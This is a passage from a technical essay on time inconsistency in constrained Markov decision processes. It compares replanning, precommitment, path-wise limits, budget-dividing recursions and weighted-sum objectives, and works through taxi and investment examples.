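Shapiro also distinguishes his requirement from the ability to solve a problem backwards, stage by stage. For example, an investor who minimises conditional value-at-risk, an average over the worst outcomes, can solve the problem stage by stage after fixing a threshold $r$ at the start. But the best $r$ depends on every scenario, so the later decisions depend on scenarios that have since become impossible. The residual budget has the same role in a CMDP. An agent that knows its budget at $Y$ can choose $q$ without any information about $U$, but calculating that budget requires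 $u$. The modified principle of Chong and colleagues therefore keeps the plan optimal without meeting Shapiro's requirement.

The requirement is at least more definite than the common advice that a good plan should never need revising. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call that principle rather vague because it does not specify which criterion applies at the later stage. In a CMDP, the agent at $Y$ revises its plan under the limit of 3 but keeps it under the residual budget, and the advice alone gives no basis for choosing between these two constraints.

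### The case for keeping the plan

Economists and philosophers have had much the same argument about agents who violate independence for other reasons, such as a special dislike of risk. One side relies on what the economist Peter Hammond called consequentialism, the principle that at each point in a decision tree, an agent should ignore how it got there and choose as if the tree began at that point. An agent that replans follows this principle. But consequentialism and sequential consistency together imply independence, which an agent with an expectation constraint violates, so it has to give up at least one of them. Replanning gives up sequential consistency, while precommitting preserves it by giving up consequentialism.

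Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends giving up consequentialism. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports his argument that critics tacitly assume consequentialism when they claim that agents with non-expected utility preferences will work against themselves. Consequentialism is a dynamic version of the separability that these agents reject, so their criticism assumes what it should prove. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* finds this argument compelling, partly because dynamic consistency is so clearly desirable.

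Machina also has a positive proposal. According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, he derives later preferences from the original ones by conditioning on the risk that the agent has already borne. If the agent reaches a history with probability $p$, and $C$ is the lottery it would otherwise have faced, it now prefers $A$ to $A'$ exactly when

$$pA + (1-p)C \;\succ\; pA' + (1-p)C$$

under its original ranking. Plan and choice then always agree. For a CMDP, this rule gives the residual budget. With $u = 4$, the lottery $C$ is a certain cost of 4, so a continuation with cost $c$ is feasible at $Y$ if $2 + c/2 \le 3$, which means $c \le 2$.

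A consequentialist can reply that in the running example, the agent at $Y$ has borne only a risk that did not materialise. With $u = 6$, precommitment means giving up 7.5 units of reward at $Y$ because of energy that the agent never used. Driving fast with probability $\tfrac34$ would have an expected cost of 3, and the agent will incur no other cost. Machina's supporters can answer that the limit applied to the whole gamble, which included $U$.

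McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, argues that the conditions used to derive independence are each plausible but can conflict, and that weakening them removes the usual foundations of expected utility. He defends resolute choice, in which an agent adjusts its present choice to the plan it adopted earlier. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* identifies the two premises McClennen questions in arguments like the one about the winter coat. The first, plan reduction, requires an agent to value a plan exactly as it values the resulting lottery over outcomes. The second, separability, is close to consequentialism and requires the agent to value the rest of a plan as it would value the same options in a new problem.

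*McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that a resolute agent's plan has to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent carries it out, because coordination over time saves resources that the agent values at both times. Constrained plans are often hard to defend when the agent carries them out. With $u = 6$, nothing that will happen from $Y$ onwards favours the plan. The plan is easier to defend at $Y$ if the agent expects to face the same problem many times and cares about its average cost over the whole series. It then has a reason to save energy at $Y$, since it will be in the traffic jam on other days.

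Hill (2020) disputes that dynamic principles really conflict with departures from expected utility. He writes about ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are uncertain, and argues that the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency incorrectly. It is unclear how much this helps with a CMDP, in which the probabilities are known and the conflict comes from the limit.

### Predicting one's later choices

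Robert Strotz proposed in 1956 that an agent that expects to replan should predict its later choices and pick the best plan that it will actually follow, a method known as consistent planning. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* describes Strotz as distinguishing between myopic and sophisticated choice. Much of Strotz's technical work concerned people who overvalue consumption in the near future, but the method also applies to constrained agents.

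At A, a sophisticated traveller predicts that they would take the detour from B′ whatever the traffic, so they drive through B. This takes 72 minutes on average, which is faster than replanning (77) but slightly slower than keeping to the best plan (71.2).

In the running example, let $u = 4$ and bring back the option of switching off the heating at $U$, which saves 3 units of cost and loses 3 units of reward. The agent must now set the switch at $x$, before it knows which road it will meet. The best plan is still to switch the heating off with probability 2/3 and always drive fast at $Y$. An agent that replans sets the switch in the same way, but then drives fast at $Y$ with probability only 3/4, so it has given up some heating to offset the cost of fast driving that it later avoids. A sophisticated agent expects to drive fast with probability $q = \tfrac34$, so it switches the heating off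 with probability only 1/3.

| Approach | Heating off | Fast at $Y$ | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 2/3 | 3/4 | 7.75 | 2.5 |
| Consistent planning | 1/3 | 3/4 | 8.25 | 3 |
| Precommitment | 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Consistent planning requires an earlier choice that the agent can adjust. In the original example the agent has no choice at $x$, so with $u = 6$ it can foresee an expected cost of 4.5 but cannot change it.

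*Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) makes a similar comparison for an investor who dislikes variance. The investor minimises $\mathrm{Var}[X_N] - 2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X_N]$, where $X_N$ is wealth after $N$ periods and $\lambda$ is the weight on expected wealth. Here too, the policy that is optimal at the start depends on the initial wealth and stops being optimal later. The alternative is an equilibrium strategy, found by treating the investor's later selves as players in a game and working backwards.

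Let $h_k$ be a positive number that measures how attractive the risky assets are in period $k$. Compared with holding only the riskless bond, their formulas imply that the two approaches improve the objective by

$$\lambda^2\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{N}(1+h_k) - 1\Big] \;\text{ with precommitment,} \qquad \lambda^2 \sum_{k=1}^{N} h_k \;\text{ with the equilibrium strategy.}$$

The two improvements are equal for one period, and the difference grows with the horizon. In their numerical example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $h_k = 0.04$, the improvement over 10 periods is 0.48 with commitment and 0.40 without it. Over 30 periods, the improvements are 2.24 and 1.20, so an investor who cannot commit loses almost half of the possible improvement.

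All these comparisons use the objective as judged at the start, which by definition favors precommitment. They measure how much an agent loses if it cannot commit to its initial plan, but they cannot show that the start is the right point from which to judge.

### When the average is the real concern

The case for the original plan is much stronger if the limit applies to a group whose members between them take all the branches. Suppose a company has 1,000 taxis and 3,000 kilowatt-hours for the day, and 500 taxis meet the traffic jam at $U$ while the other 500 reach the clear road at $Y$. If $u = 6$, the taxis in the jam use all 3,000, so the others have to drive carefully. If each taxi at $Y$ replanned with its own limit of 3, the company would exceed its limit by 1,500. If $u = 0$, the taxis at $Y$ could all drive fast and use only 2,000, but replanning would reduce the company's reward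 by 1,250 units and leave half of its energy unused.

Shapiro's requirement now supports the plan, because half of the fleet is at $U$ and so $U$ is not an impossible scenario. The residual budget of $6 - u$ is now the actual energy left for each taxi at $Y$ once the taxis at $U$ have used theirs. A manager who recalculates after the fleet splits faces the same limit, $u/2 + 2q \le 3$, and finds the same $q$.

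Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz formalize this idea. They use the whole probability distribution of the investor's wealth as the state, instead of the wealth itself. This distribution changes in a fully predictable way under a given policy, and Bellman's equation then holds. They note that the distribution can represent a continuum of investors with different levels of wealth. If everyone starts with the same wealth, the resulting policy is the precommitment policy, so behaviour that is inconsistent for a single investor is consistent for the population. Carpentier and colleagues describe the corresponding result for expectation constraints. Their optimal rules also take the probability distribution as the state and are time consistent, but changing the limit requires recomputing them, and the calculation is usually intractable.

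The mathematics works equally well for a single taxi, because we can always describe it as a population of possible taxis. But the other taxis use energy only in a real fleet.

Real fleets are also finite. If each of the 1,000 taxis meets the jam independently with probability 1/2, the number in the jam has a standard deviation of about 16. With $u = 4$ and 520 taxis in the jam, a manager with a strict energy total of 3,000 would lower $q$ at $Y$ from 0.5 to about 0.48. This small correction responds to energy that taxis have actually used.

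The correction is much larger if the taxis hit the jam on the same days. Suppose snow puts the entire fleet in the jam on half of all days, and the roads are clear on the rest. With $u = 4$ and $q = \tfrac12$, the fleet uses 4,000 on a bad day and 2,000 on a good one. The average is 3,000, which suits a company that pays for its energy by the year. But if 3,000 is the most that its chargers can deliver in a day, the 1,000 saved on a good day can't be used on a bad one, and the taxis at $Y$ gain nothing by saving energy.

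It also matters whether the group can share the cost. If one taxi saves energy, another can use it. Suppose instead that the cost is a risk of injury to the passenger, with $u = 0$. The plan then gives every passenger at $Y$ a risk of 4 and every passenger at $U$ a risk of zero. The average of 2 is within the limit of 3, but the zero risk to passengers stuck in traffic at $U$ does not make passengers at $Y$ any safer.

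## Can the constraint be kept and the inconsistency removed?

An agent at $Y$ that ignores the unrealised branch must choose the same $q$ for every $u$. If it must also keep the expected cost from $x$ within 3, $q$ can be at most $(6-u)/4$, which is zero at $u = 6$. Always driving carefully is therefore the only rule that ignores $u$ and meets the limit in every solvable version of the example. It earns 5, while the best plan earns up to 10.

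Any repair therefore involves a tradeoff. Limiting the cost of every path reduces the reward. If the agent instead divides a budget among later states, it keeps the reward, but the choice at $Y$ still depends on $u$. Limits that apply only to later decisions remove this dependence, but the average cost from $x$ can then exceed 3.

### A limit on every path

A path-wise constraint requires $P(Z \le d) = 1$, where $Z$ is the total cost of the realised history. In the running example, driving fast costs 4, so any $q$ above zero leads to a cost above 3 with probability at least $q/2$. The agent therefore has to drive carefully every time. If $u$ is greater than 3, half of all histories break the limit before the agent makes any choice, so no policy is feasible.

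When a feasible policy exists, this constraint removes the reversal. An agent that starts at $Y$ with a path-wise limit of 3 also drives carefully, so the plan and the fresh solution agree. More generally, whether a history through $Y$ meets the limit does not depend on any other history. If the agent has incurred a cost of $k$ so far, every continuation must cost at most $d - k$. Unlike the residual budget, this remaining budget has no term for other branches.

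The remaining budget does depend on the past, so it has to become part of the state, a technique known as state augmentation. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, uses it to turn the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP. In the notation used here, with a finite horizon and costs that are never negative, the recursion is

$$V_t(s,b) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}\big(s',\, b - c(s,a)\big) \Big\},$$

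where $V_t(s,b) = -\infty$ whenever $b$ is negative, and $V_T(s,b) = 0$ otherwise. The value $-\infty$ works as an unlimited penalty for overspending. (With a discount factor $\gamma$ on costs, the next budget is $(b - c(s,a))/\gamma$.)

At $Y$ with $b = 3$, careful driving earns 10 and leaves a budget of 3, while fast driving leaves $-1$, so $V(Y,3) = 10$. At $U$ the value is 0 if $u \le 3$ and $-\infty$ otherwise. The value at $x$ is therefore 5 for $u \le 3$. For larger $u$ it is correctly $-\infty$, since the problem has no solution.

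Piunovskiy also shows that, under mild conditions, a deterministic policy is optimal when the state includes the budget. Randomising does not help, because a random choice between two actions meets a path-wise limit only if both actions meet it.

His main example is a single-server queue whose operator can pay a fee $e$ per step to make the server work faster. Customers who arrive while the server is busy leave, and the operator pays a penalty for each one. Total spending on fast service must stay within a fixed budget on every path. With discounted penalties and undiscounted fees, the best policy is to pay for fast service whenever the server is busy and at least $e$ of the budget remains. This problem always has a feasible policy because the operator can always choose normal speed, whereas the agent in the running example cannot avoid the cost at $U$. Piunovskiy notes that path-wise problems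 frequently have no feasible policy and suggests this may be why they have received less attention.

For long-run averages, the agent does not need to track a budget, because a finite amount of past cost has no effect on the average. Ross and Varadarajan's *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* covers problems in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It shows that if any policy meets the path-wise limit, some stationary policy that meets it is nearly optimal, and linear programming can find one. Their *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* extends the existence result to problems with separate chains. Under an expectation constraint, a nearly optimal stationary policy does not always exist.

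### What the stricter limit costs

The path-wise limit can greatly reduce the reward. For $u$ between 0 and 2, the best plan earns 10 under the expectation constraint and 5 under the path-wise limit. At $u = 3$, the reward falls from 8.75 to 5. The expected cost under the path-wise limit is only $u/2$, so at least half of the original allowance of 3 goes unused.

Raising the path-wise limit to 4 would permit fast driving. For $u \le 4$ the agent then drives fast every time and earns 10, but its expected cost is $u/2 + 2$, which exceeds 3 when $u > 2$. No path-wise limit leads to $q = \tfrac12$, because each limit either permits fast driving or forbids it.

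In the "squander or save" example, a path-wise limit of 0.3 on the share of time spent broke rules out both squandering after a win and buying the yacht after a loss. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, expected enjoyment is $0.1 \cdot 30 + 0.9 \cdot 10 = 12$, compared with 14 for the best plan under the expectation constraint, or 17.75 with randomisation. Chong and colleagues still consider the path-wise limit an improvement, because it doesn't allow reckless behaviour after a win just because wins are rare. They add a variant in which winners and losers can both buy a yacht. The path-wise limit allows the purchase after a win but not after a loss, as most people would expect of a sensible limit.

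Haviv recommended path-wise limits in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, but they make his example infeasible. Half of all histories enter chain 1 and exceed the limit there, whatever the agent does at $y$. According to Chong and colleagues, Haviv noticed this problem but did not offer a solution.

Infeasibility can also make rankings inconsistent. With $u = 4$, at $x$ every plan breaks the path-wise limit, so careful and fast driving tie if all infeasible plans count as equally bad. At $Y$, careful driving is feasible and ranks higher. Full independence fails here for the same reason as under a limit of zero on a nonnegative expected cost, because a path-wise constraint is a limit of zero on the probability that $Z$ exceeds $d$. The weaker one-way condition still holds, so there is a policy that is optimal at every history.

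A chance constraint, a compromise that allows the total cost to exceed the limit with a small probability $\delta$, brings the reversal back. For $u \le 3$ and $\delta \le \tfrac12$, the probability of exceeding 3 is $q/2$ when measured from $x$, so the plan can use $q = 2\delta$. An agent that starts at $Y$ with the same $\delta$ can use only $q = \delta$. The difference arises because the probability of a violation is again an average over branches, so the branch through $U$ allows extra violations at $Y$.

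### A budget for each possible next state

Another approach keeps the expectation constraint and makes the changing limit part of the problem. At each step the agent chooses an action and also promises a budget $b'(s')$ to each possible next state $s'$. The promised budgets may differ, but together with the immediate cost, their average must fit within the current budget:

$$V_t(s,b) = \max_{a,\,b'} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}\big(s', b'(s')\big) \Big\}$$

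$$\text{subject to} \quad c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b'(s') \le b.$$

As before, the value at the end is 0 if the budget is nonnegative and $-\infty$ otherwise. To carry out the solution, the agent takes the chosen action, observes the next state, looks up the budget it assigned to that state and continues with that budget. If actions may be random, the agent can assign different budgets after different actions, and the constraint averages over actions as well as next states.

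Piunovskiy credits Chen and Blankenship with proposing actions of this form in 2004. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, prove a version for deterministic policies and a broad class of constraints that includes expectation constraints. In their proof, the expected future costs of any feasible plan at each next state form a valid set of promises. Conversely, if the continuation at every next state stays within its promised budget, the costs average out to at most $b$. The recursion therefore considers every feasible plan and no others.

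In the running example with randomised actions, the values at the two later states are

$$V(Y,b) = 10 + 2.5\,\min(b,4) \;\text{ for } b \ge 0, \qquad V(U,b) = 0 \;\text{ for } b \ge u,$$

and $-\infty$ for smaller budgets. At $x$ the agent chooses $b_U$ and $b_Y$ so that $\tfrac12 b_U + \tfrac12 b_Y \le 3$. Any budget at $U$ beyond $u$ is wasted, so it sets $b_U = u$ and $b_Y = 6 - u$. At $Y$ this leads to $q = \min(1, (6-u)/4)$, which is exactly the original plan.

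So the recursion finds the residual budget without needing the optimal plan in advance. This matters more when the agent also has a choice at $U$. In the earlier variant with $u = 4$ and a heating switch, budget is worth more at $Y$ than at $U$, so the agent gives $Y$ the 4 units it can use and leaves 2 for $U$, which again reproduces the optimal plan.

The choice at $Y$ still depends on $u$. With $u = 4$, the agent arrives at $Y$ with a budget of 2, and with $u = 5$ it arrives with 1. It can now choose its action from the state and the budget alone, and its plan is optimal for that pair. The policy is time consistent in the sense of Carpentier and colleagues once the parameters include the constraint level. But the budget is 2 and not 3 only because of the cost at $U$. The augmented state records the commitment made at $x$, so acting on that record amounts to precommitment.

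The same comparison explains why path-wise limits behave differently. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, writes both kinds of constraint as special cases of one recursion, which takes a weighted sum of the promised budgets for an expectation constraint and their maximum for a path-wise one. Promising more to $U$ therefore leaves less for $Y$ under an expectation constraint, while a path-wise constraint lets the agent promise the whole remaining budget to both.

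### Does a consistent measure of risk help?

Replacing the expected cost with a measure of risk may not remove the inconsistency, because some measures of risk cause inconsistencies of their own. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone give an example with a limit on variance. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the second stage costs at least 10. If the agent keeps the second-stage cost at 10, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent must choose a second-stage cost of 20 when the first stage costs nothing. The total is then always 20 and the variance is zero, but the agent has deliberately incurred 10 more than necessary.

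To avoid this, Chow and Pavone measure risk one step at a time. The risk at a given step is the immediate cost plus a one-step measure $\rho$ of the risk at the next state. The one-step measure must satisfy certain conditions, including that a cost never counts as riskier than another if it is lower in every outcome. The resulting risk measure is time-consistent, which means that if two cost sequences agree up to some later time, and one is no riskier than the other in every state at that time, it is also no riskier now.

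The ordinary expectation already has this property, so using a consistent measure is not enough to remove the reversal. Other measures in the class also fail to remove it in the running example. One adds the average amount by which the cost exceeds the mean to the mean itself. With $u = 0$, always driving fast costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. The mean is 2 and the average excess is 1, so the risk from $x$ is 3, which just meets the limit. At $Y$ the cost is certain to be 4, so the same plan exceeds the limit. The reversal remains because consistency concerns how the measure orders cost sequences, while the constraint depends on whether their risk exceeds a fixed limit.

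Chow and Pavone acknowledge this, citing Osogami and Morimura, and restore time consistency by letting the threshold change along the way. They call the changing threshold the "risk-to-go". If $R^{\pi}(s)$ is the risk of the optimal policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards, their update is

$$r_{k+1} = r_k + R^{\pi}(s_{k+1}) - R^{\pi}(s_k).$$

With $u = 4$, the optimal plan has an expected cost of 3 from $x$, 4 from $U$ and 2 from $Y$. The threshold therefore moves from 3 to 4 at $U$ and to 2 at $Y$, the same budgets as in the recursion. With $u = 0$, the threshold at $Y$ becomes 5, while the residual budget is 6, because this formula gives part of the unused allowance to $U$. Both values are loose enough to allow fast driving. Like the residual budget, the formula requires an optimal policy to begin with.

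Chow and Pavone test the method on "squander or save", which they attribute to Haviv, although Chong and colleagues devised it. With a 10 per cent chance of winning and a limit of 0.3, they report that the recursion leads to saving after a win and no yacht after a loss, which gives an expected enjoyment of 12. They present this as the time-consistent answer.

The calculation contains an error. The plan to squander after a win and go without a yacht after a loss also meets the limit, with an expected share of 0.28, and its expected enjoyment is 14. Their recursion therefore selects the plan they describe as time-inconsistent. The update formula then gives thresholds of 1.02 after a win and 0.22 after a loss, instead of the 0.165 and 0.315 they report. The method makes the plan consistent by giving the winner a threshold that no behaviour can exceed, so the example does not show that it removes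 the recklessness that troubled Chong and colleagues. The general theorem is unaffected.

*On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* rejects a moving threshold for safety limits, arguing that a safety guarantee should not change with previous outcomes. It also objects that computing the feasible promises at every step takes more work as the number of states, actions and constraints grows.

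### Limits only on decisions that are still open

Chong and colleagues make a different proposal, based on their view that a constraint should cover only what the agent controls. In problems like Haviv's, they replace the path-wise limit with a separate expectation constraint on each chain, then drop the constraint on chain 1. Action $b$ satisfies the remaining constraints on chains 2 and 3, so it is now best from both $x$ and $y$.

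The closest equivalent in the running example is a limit of 3 on the expected cost of the choice at $Y$. This gives $4q \le 3$, so $q = \tfrac34$ for every $u$. (Separate limits on the outcomes of careful and fast driving would forbid fast driving, as a path-wise limit does.) The plan made at $x$ and the choice made at $Y$ agree, and neither depends on $U$. The agent behaves just like one that replans, but it no longer breaks any limit, because the limit on the average from $x$ has been removed.

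Another option is to keep that limit and add the new one at $Y$. The table below shows the best $q$, as judged from $x$, under each arrangement.

| $u$ | Average limit at $x$ | Path-wise limit | Limit at $Y$ only | Limits at $x$ and $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | infeasible | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/4 | infeasible | 3/4 | 1/4 |
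| 6 | 0 | infeasible | 3/4 | 0 |

With both limits, $q$ is the smaller of $\tfrac34$ and $(6-u)/4$. For $u \le 3$, the extra limit stops the agent from planning to exceed the limit at $Y$, and the reversal disappears. For $u > 3$, the extra limit has no effect, because the plan still has to make up for the cost at $U$, while an agent that starts at $Y$ would choose $\tfrac34$. Adding limits therefore does not remove the dependence on $U$ as long as the limit on the average from $x$ remains binding.

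*On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* encounters this problem. It imposes the same safety limit at every state where the outcome is still undecided, and gives each of these states its own Lagrange multiplier. It then sets up a game in which the agent chooses actions to reduce its cost and an opponent raises the multipliers wherever a limit is broken. It calculates the game's value state by state, much as one solves an ordinary MDP.

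The paper applies the method to a version of Haviv's example in which action $a$ costs 20, action $b$ costs 10, and the shares of bad states become probabilities of ending up somewhere unsafe. At $y$, action $b$ has a risk of 0.1, which is under the limit of 0.125, so the opponent gains nothing from a positive multiplier and the agent chooses $b$. The paper concludes that $b$ is also optimal from $x$ and that Bellman's principle therefore holds.

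But the calculation at $x$ counts only the risk from chain 1, which is $0.5 \cdot 0.2 = 0.1$. This is within the limit, so there is no penalty. Action $b$ adds another $0.5 \cdot 0.1 = 0.05$, for a total of 0.15, and the paper itself gives this total when it calls $b$ infeasible from $x$. If the calculation included the full risk, the opponent would raise the multiplier at $x$ without bound, and the agent would have to choose $a$. The method reaches $b$ only by ignoring one of its own limits, which is in effect what Chong and colleagues propose.

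### Which decisions does a limit cover?

Dropping the limit at $x$ works in these examples because the agent has no choice there. Suppose the taxi could also stay at home. Setting out is then a decision whose consequences include everything that may happen at $U$ and $Y$. Limiting the expected cost of setting out to 3 gives $u/2 + 2q \le 3$, which is the original constraint. If this constraint applies together with the limit at $Y$, the reversal returns for $u$ between 3 and 6.

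Chong and colleagues consider a choice at $x$ and argue that a constraint there would still misrepresent the impact of the actions at $y$. That seems right, but they don't say what should limit the choice at $x$ instead. One could attribute the cost at $U$ to the decision to set out and the cost at $Y$ to the driver's choice of speed. In a long process, though, almost every cost follows from several earlier decisions, and someone has to decide how to divide it among them.

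Local limits can also waste reward when the agent controls both branches. With the heating switch and $u = 4$, limiting the expected cost to 3 at $U$ and at $Y$ separately makes the agent behave as it did under consistent planning. It earns 8.25, compared with 9 under the single limit at $x$. Both plans have an expected cost of 3, but the plan under the single limit saves more energy at $U$, where saving gives up less reward, and uses it at $Y$. Separate limits are consistent because they prevent this exchange. Preventing it serves no purpose for a shared resource such as a fleet's energy, but may be what the designer wants for risks to different passengers.

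### What the repairs cost to compute

With an expectation constraint and randomised policies, the linear programme already finds the optimal plan efficiently, so an agent that only wants that plan has no need to divide budgets. The recursions matter when the policy has to be deterministic or when the constraint is path-wise. Chance constraints need them too, and so do "anytime" constraints, which apply to the running total at every step. (An anytime limit is stricter than a limit on the final total only if some costs are negative, as when a vehicle recharges on the way.)

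As McMahan notes, finding the best deterministic policy for these problems is NP-hard even with one constraint, and allowing randomisation removes the difficulty only for expectation constraints.

Tracking the remaining budget is difficult partly because it can take so many values. If each step $t$ can add a cost of either 0 or $2^t$, every combination of choices leads to a different total, and after 30 steps there are over a billion. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for anytime constraints in general, even finding a policy with a non-trivial guarantee on its reward is NP-hard. They therefore relax the limit from $B$ to $B + \epsilon$. Their method groups similar running totals and rounds them so that it never overestimates the cost. This rules out no policy that meets the true limit, so the policy it finds has at least as much expected reward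 as the best of them. The method takes polynomial time if the largest possible cost is not too large compared with the size of the problem or the budget.

With a single constraint, it is possible to approximate the reward instead. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a scheme for finding near-optimal deterministic policies under an expectation, path-wise or anytime constraint. The scheme's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the accuracy required.

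McMahan's 2025 paper covers a wider range of problems, including those with several types of constraint at once. It uses the budget-dividing recursion, in which even a single step is hard to compute. Suppose each possible next state can receive either no budget or a fixed amount that brings more reward. Choosing which states receive that amount is then a knapsack problem, which means selecting the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, and is NP-hard.

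The algorithm avoids the difficulty by assigning budgets to the next states one at a time and keeping a running total of what it has promised. After each assignment it rounds the total up to a multiple of a small unit $\ell$, so that only a manageable number of totals can occur. It rounds the budgets in the same way, and loosens the comparison with the limit enough that rounding never excludes a plan that was feasible. The errors build up over both the steps and the states. With $S$ states and $H$ steps, choosing

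$$\ell = \frac{\epsilon}{1 + (S+1)H}$$

keeps the total excess within $\epsilon$.

The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy under the exact limit, and exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. For a chance constraint, both the limit and the permitted probability of exceeding it rise by $\epsilon$. In the running example with $u = 2.1$, always driving fast exceeds the limit by only 0.05, so an algorithm with $\epsilon = 0.05$ may return that policy, which earns twice as much as a deterministic agent can under the exact limit. A designer who can't accept any excess can run the algorithm with a limit of $3 - \epsilon$, but the policy is then only guaranteed to earn at least as much as the best policy under that stricter limit.

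A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With a single constraint, the bound in the paper grows with the seventh power of the horizon and the sixth power of the number of states, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by eight. Each further constraint raises these exponents. McMahan proves that some such dependence is unavoidable, because if the number of constraints grows in proportion to a power of the problem's size, even finding a policy that meets them all to within $\epsilon$ is NP-hard. For continuous states, a similar guarantee holds for expectation, path-wise and anytime constraints if rewards, costs and transitions vary smoothly, but the policy may then also fall short of the best reward by $\epsilon$.

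## Can several objectives be combined consistently without a constraint?

An agent that pays a fixed price for each unit of cost has no limit to meet and no budget to track. In the running example, the agent drives fast at $Y$ exactly when the price $w$ is below 2.5, as we saw earlier. Judged from $x$, its objective is

$$5 + 5q - w\Big(\frac{u}{2} + 2q\Big) = 5 - \frac{wu}{2} + (5 - 2w)\,q.$$

The cost at $U$ affects only the constant part, so the plan made at $x$ and the choice made at $Y$ agree for every $u$.

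A fixed price also coordinates decisions on different branches. In the heating variant with $u = 4$, a price of 2 leads the agent to switch the heating off and drive fast, which earns 8.5 at an expected cost of 2.5. With separate limits of 3 at $U$ and $Y$, the agent earned less, 8.25, at a higher cost of 3. A fixed price removes the need to divide a budget between the branches, because the agent applies the same price on each.

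The drawback, as before, is that the agent has no control over its average cost, which rises with $u$.

Sometimes the price is easy to find. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that has to reduce both travel time and pollution. Economists can put a value on lost working time, and the operator pays for pollution with credits that trade on an open market. Because the market price keeps changing, the operator can compute in advance a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every price. In the running example, "always fast" and "always careful" are the only two policies needed.

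### The case for weighted sums

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under fairly mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine objectives. Suppose that each objective $i$ ranks lotteries by an expected utility $V_i$, and that the combined ranking also satisfies the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Harsanyi adds a condition called Pareto indifference: two lotteries that are equally good for every objective are equally good overall. The combined ranking then has an expected utility of the form

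$$V(A) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(A),$$

with the same constant $c$ and weights $w_i$ for every lottery $A$.

In outline, the proof uses Pareto indifference to show that $V$ can depend on a lottery only through $V_1, V_2, \ldots$, so $V$ is some function $g$ of them. Mixing two lotteries averages each $V_i$, and it must average $V$ with the same weights. So $g$ preserves averages, which makes it linear apart from a constant.

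Pareto indifference is hard to object to, and a constrained objective satisfies it because it ranks lotteries with the same expected reward and cost equally. But a constrained objective is not a weighted sum, so by Harsanyi's theorem it must break one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This also gives the earlier conclusion about independence and continuity.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights or guarantee that they are positive. They are positive under a stronger condition, which requires the combined ranking to prefer any option that is better for some objectives and worse for none. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, uses the weaker condition so that the combined ranking can go against a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. He also points out that the theorem assumes shared probabilities,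 so it can fail when the objectives belong to people who disagree about how likely each outcome is.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a similar result for MDPs in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a single reward on states and actions ranks all policies the same way as some multi-objective criterion, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle this case, because a process that runs forever can have infinitely many histories, and its policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

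Constrained objectives therefore have no equivalent reward, except in degenerate cases. In the running example with $u$ between 2 and 6, policies get better as $q$ rises to $(6-u)/4$ and are infeasible above that. The expected total of any single reward is linear in $q$, so it cannot rise and then drop. The case $u \le 2$ is degenerate because every policy is feasible and the original reward ranks them correctly.

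Skalse and Abate require the reward to match the whole ranking of policies because a learning method rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the others matters too. Matching only the best policy would be easy, since every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some reward. But the designer would need to know the policy already to construct that reward.

### When objectives have different discount factors

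A weighted sum is consistent only if all the objectives have the same discount factor. Pitis illustrates the problem with an example he calls the Procrastinator's Peril. At each step, an agent either works or plays. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
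|---|---|---|
| Always play | $0.5/(1-0.5)$ | 1.00 |
| Always work | $0.3/(1-0.9)$ | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | $0.5 + 0.9 \cdot 3$ | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | $0.75 + 0.81 \cdot 3$ | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same problem and again finds it best to play for one more day. If it replans every day, it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

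This example has no randomness and no limit, so its reversal has a different cause from the one at $Y$. Judged today, playing today adds 0.5 and gives up 0.3 of work, while playing tomorrow adds only 0.25 and gives up 0.27. When tomorrow comes, playing that day adds 0.5 and gives up 0.3. The sum therefore violates the memorylessness axiom. "Play once, then work" scores 3.20 and "always work" scores 3.00, but adding a day of play before each reverses their order, with scores of 3.18 and 3.20.

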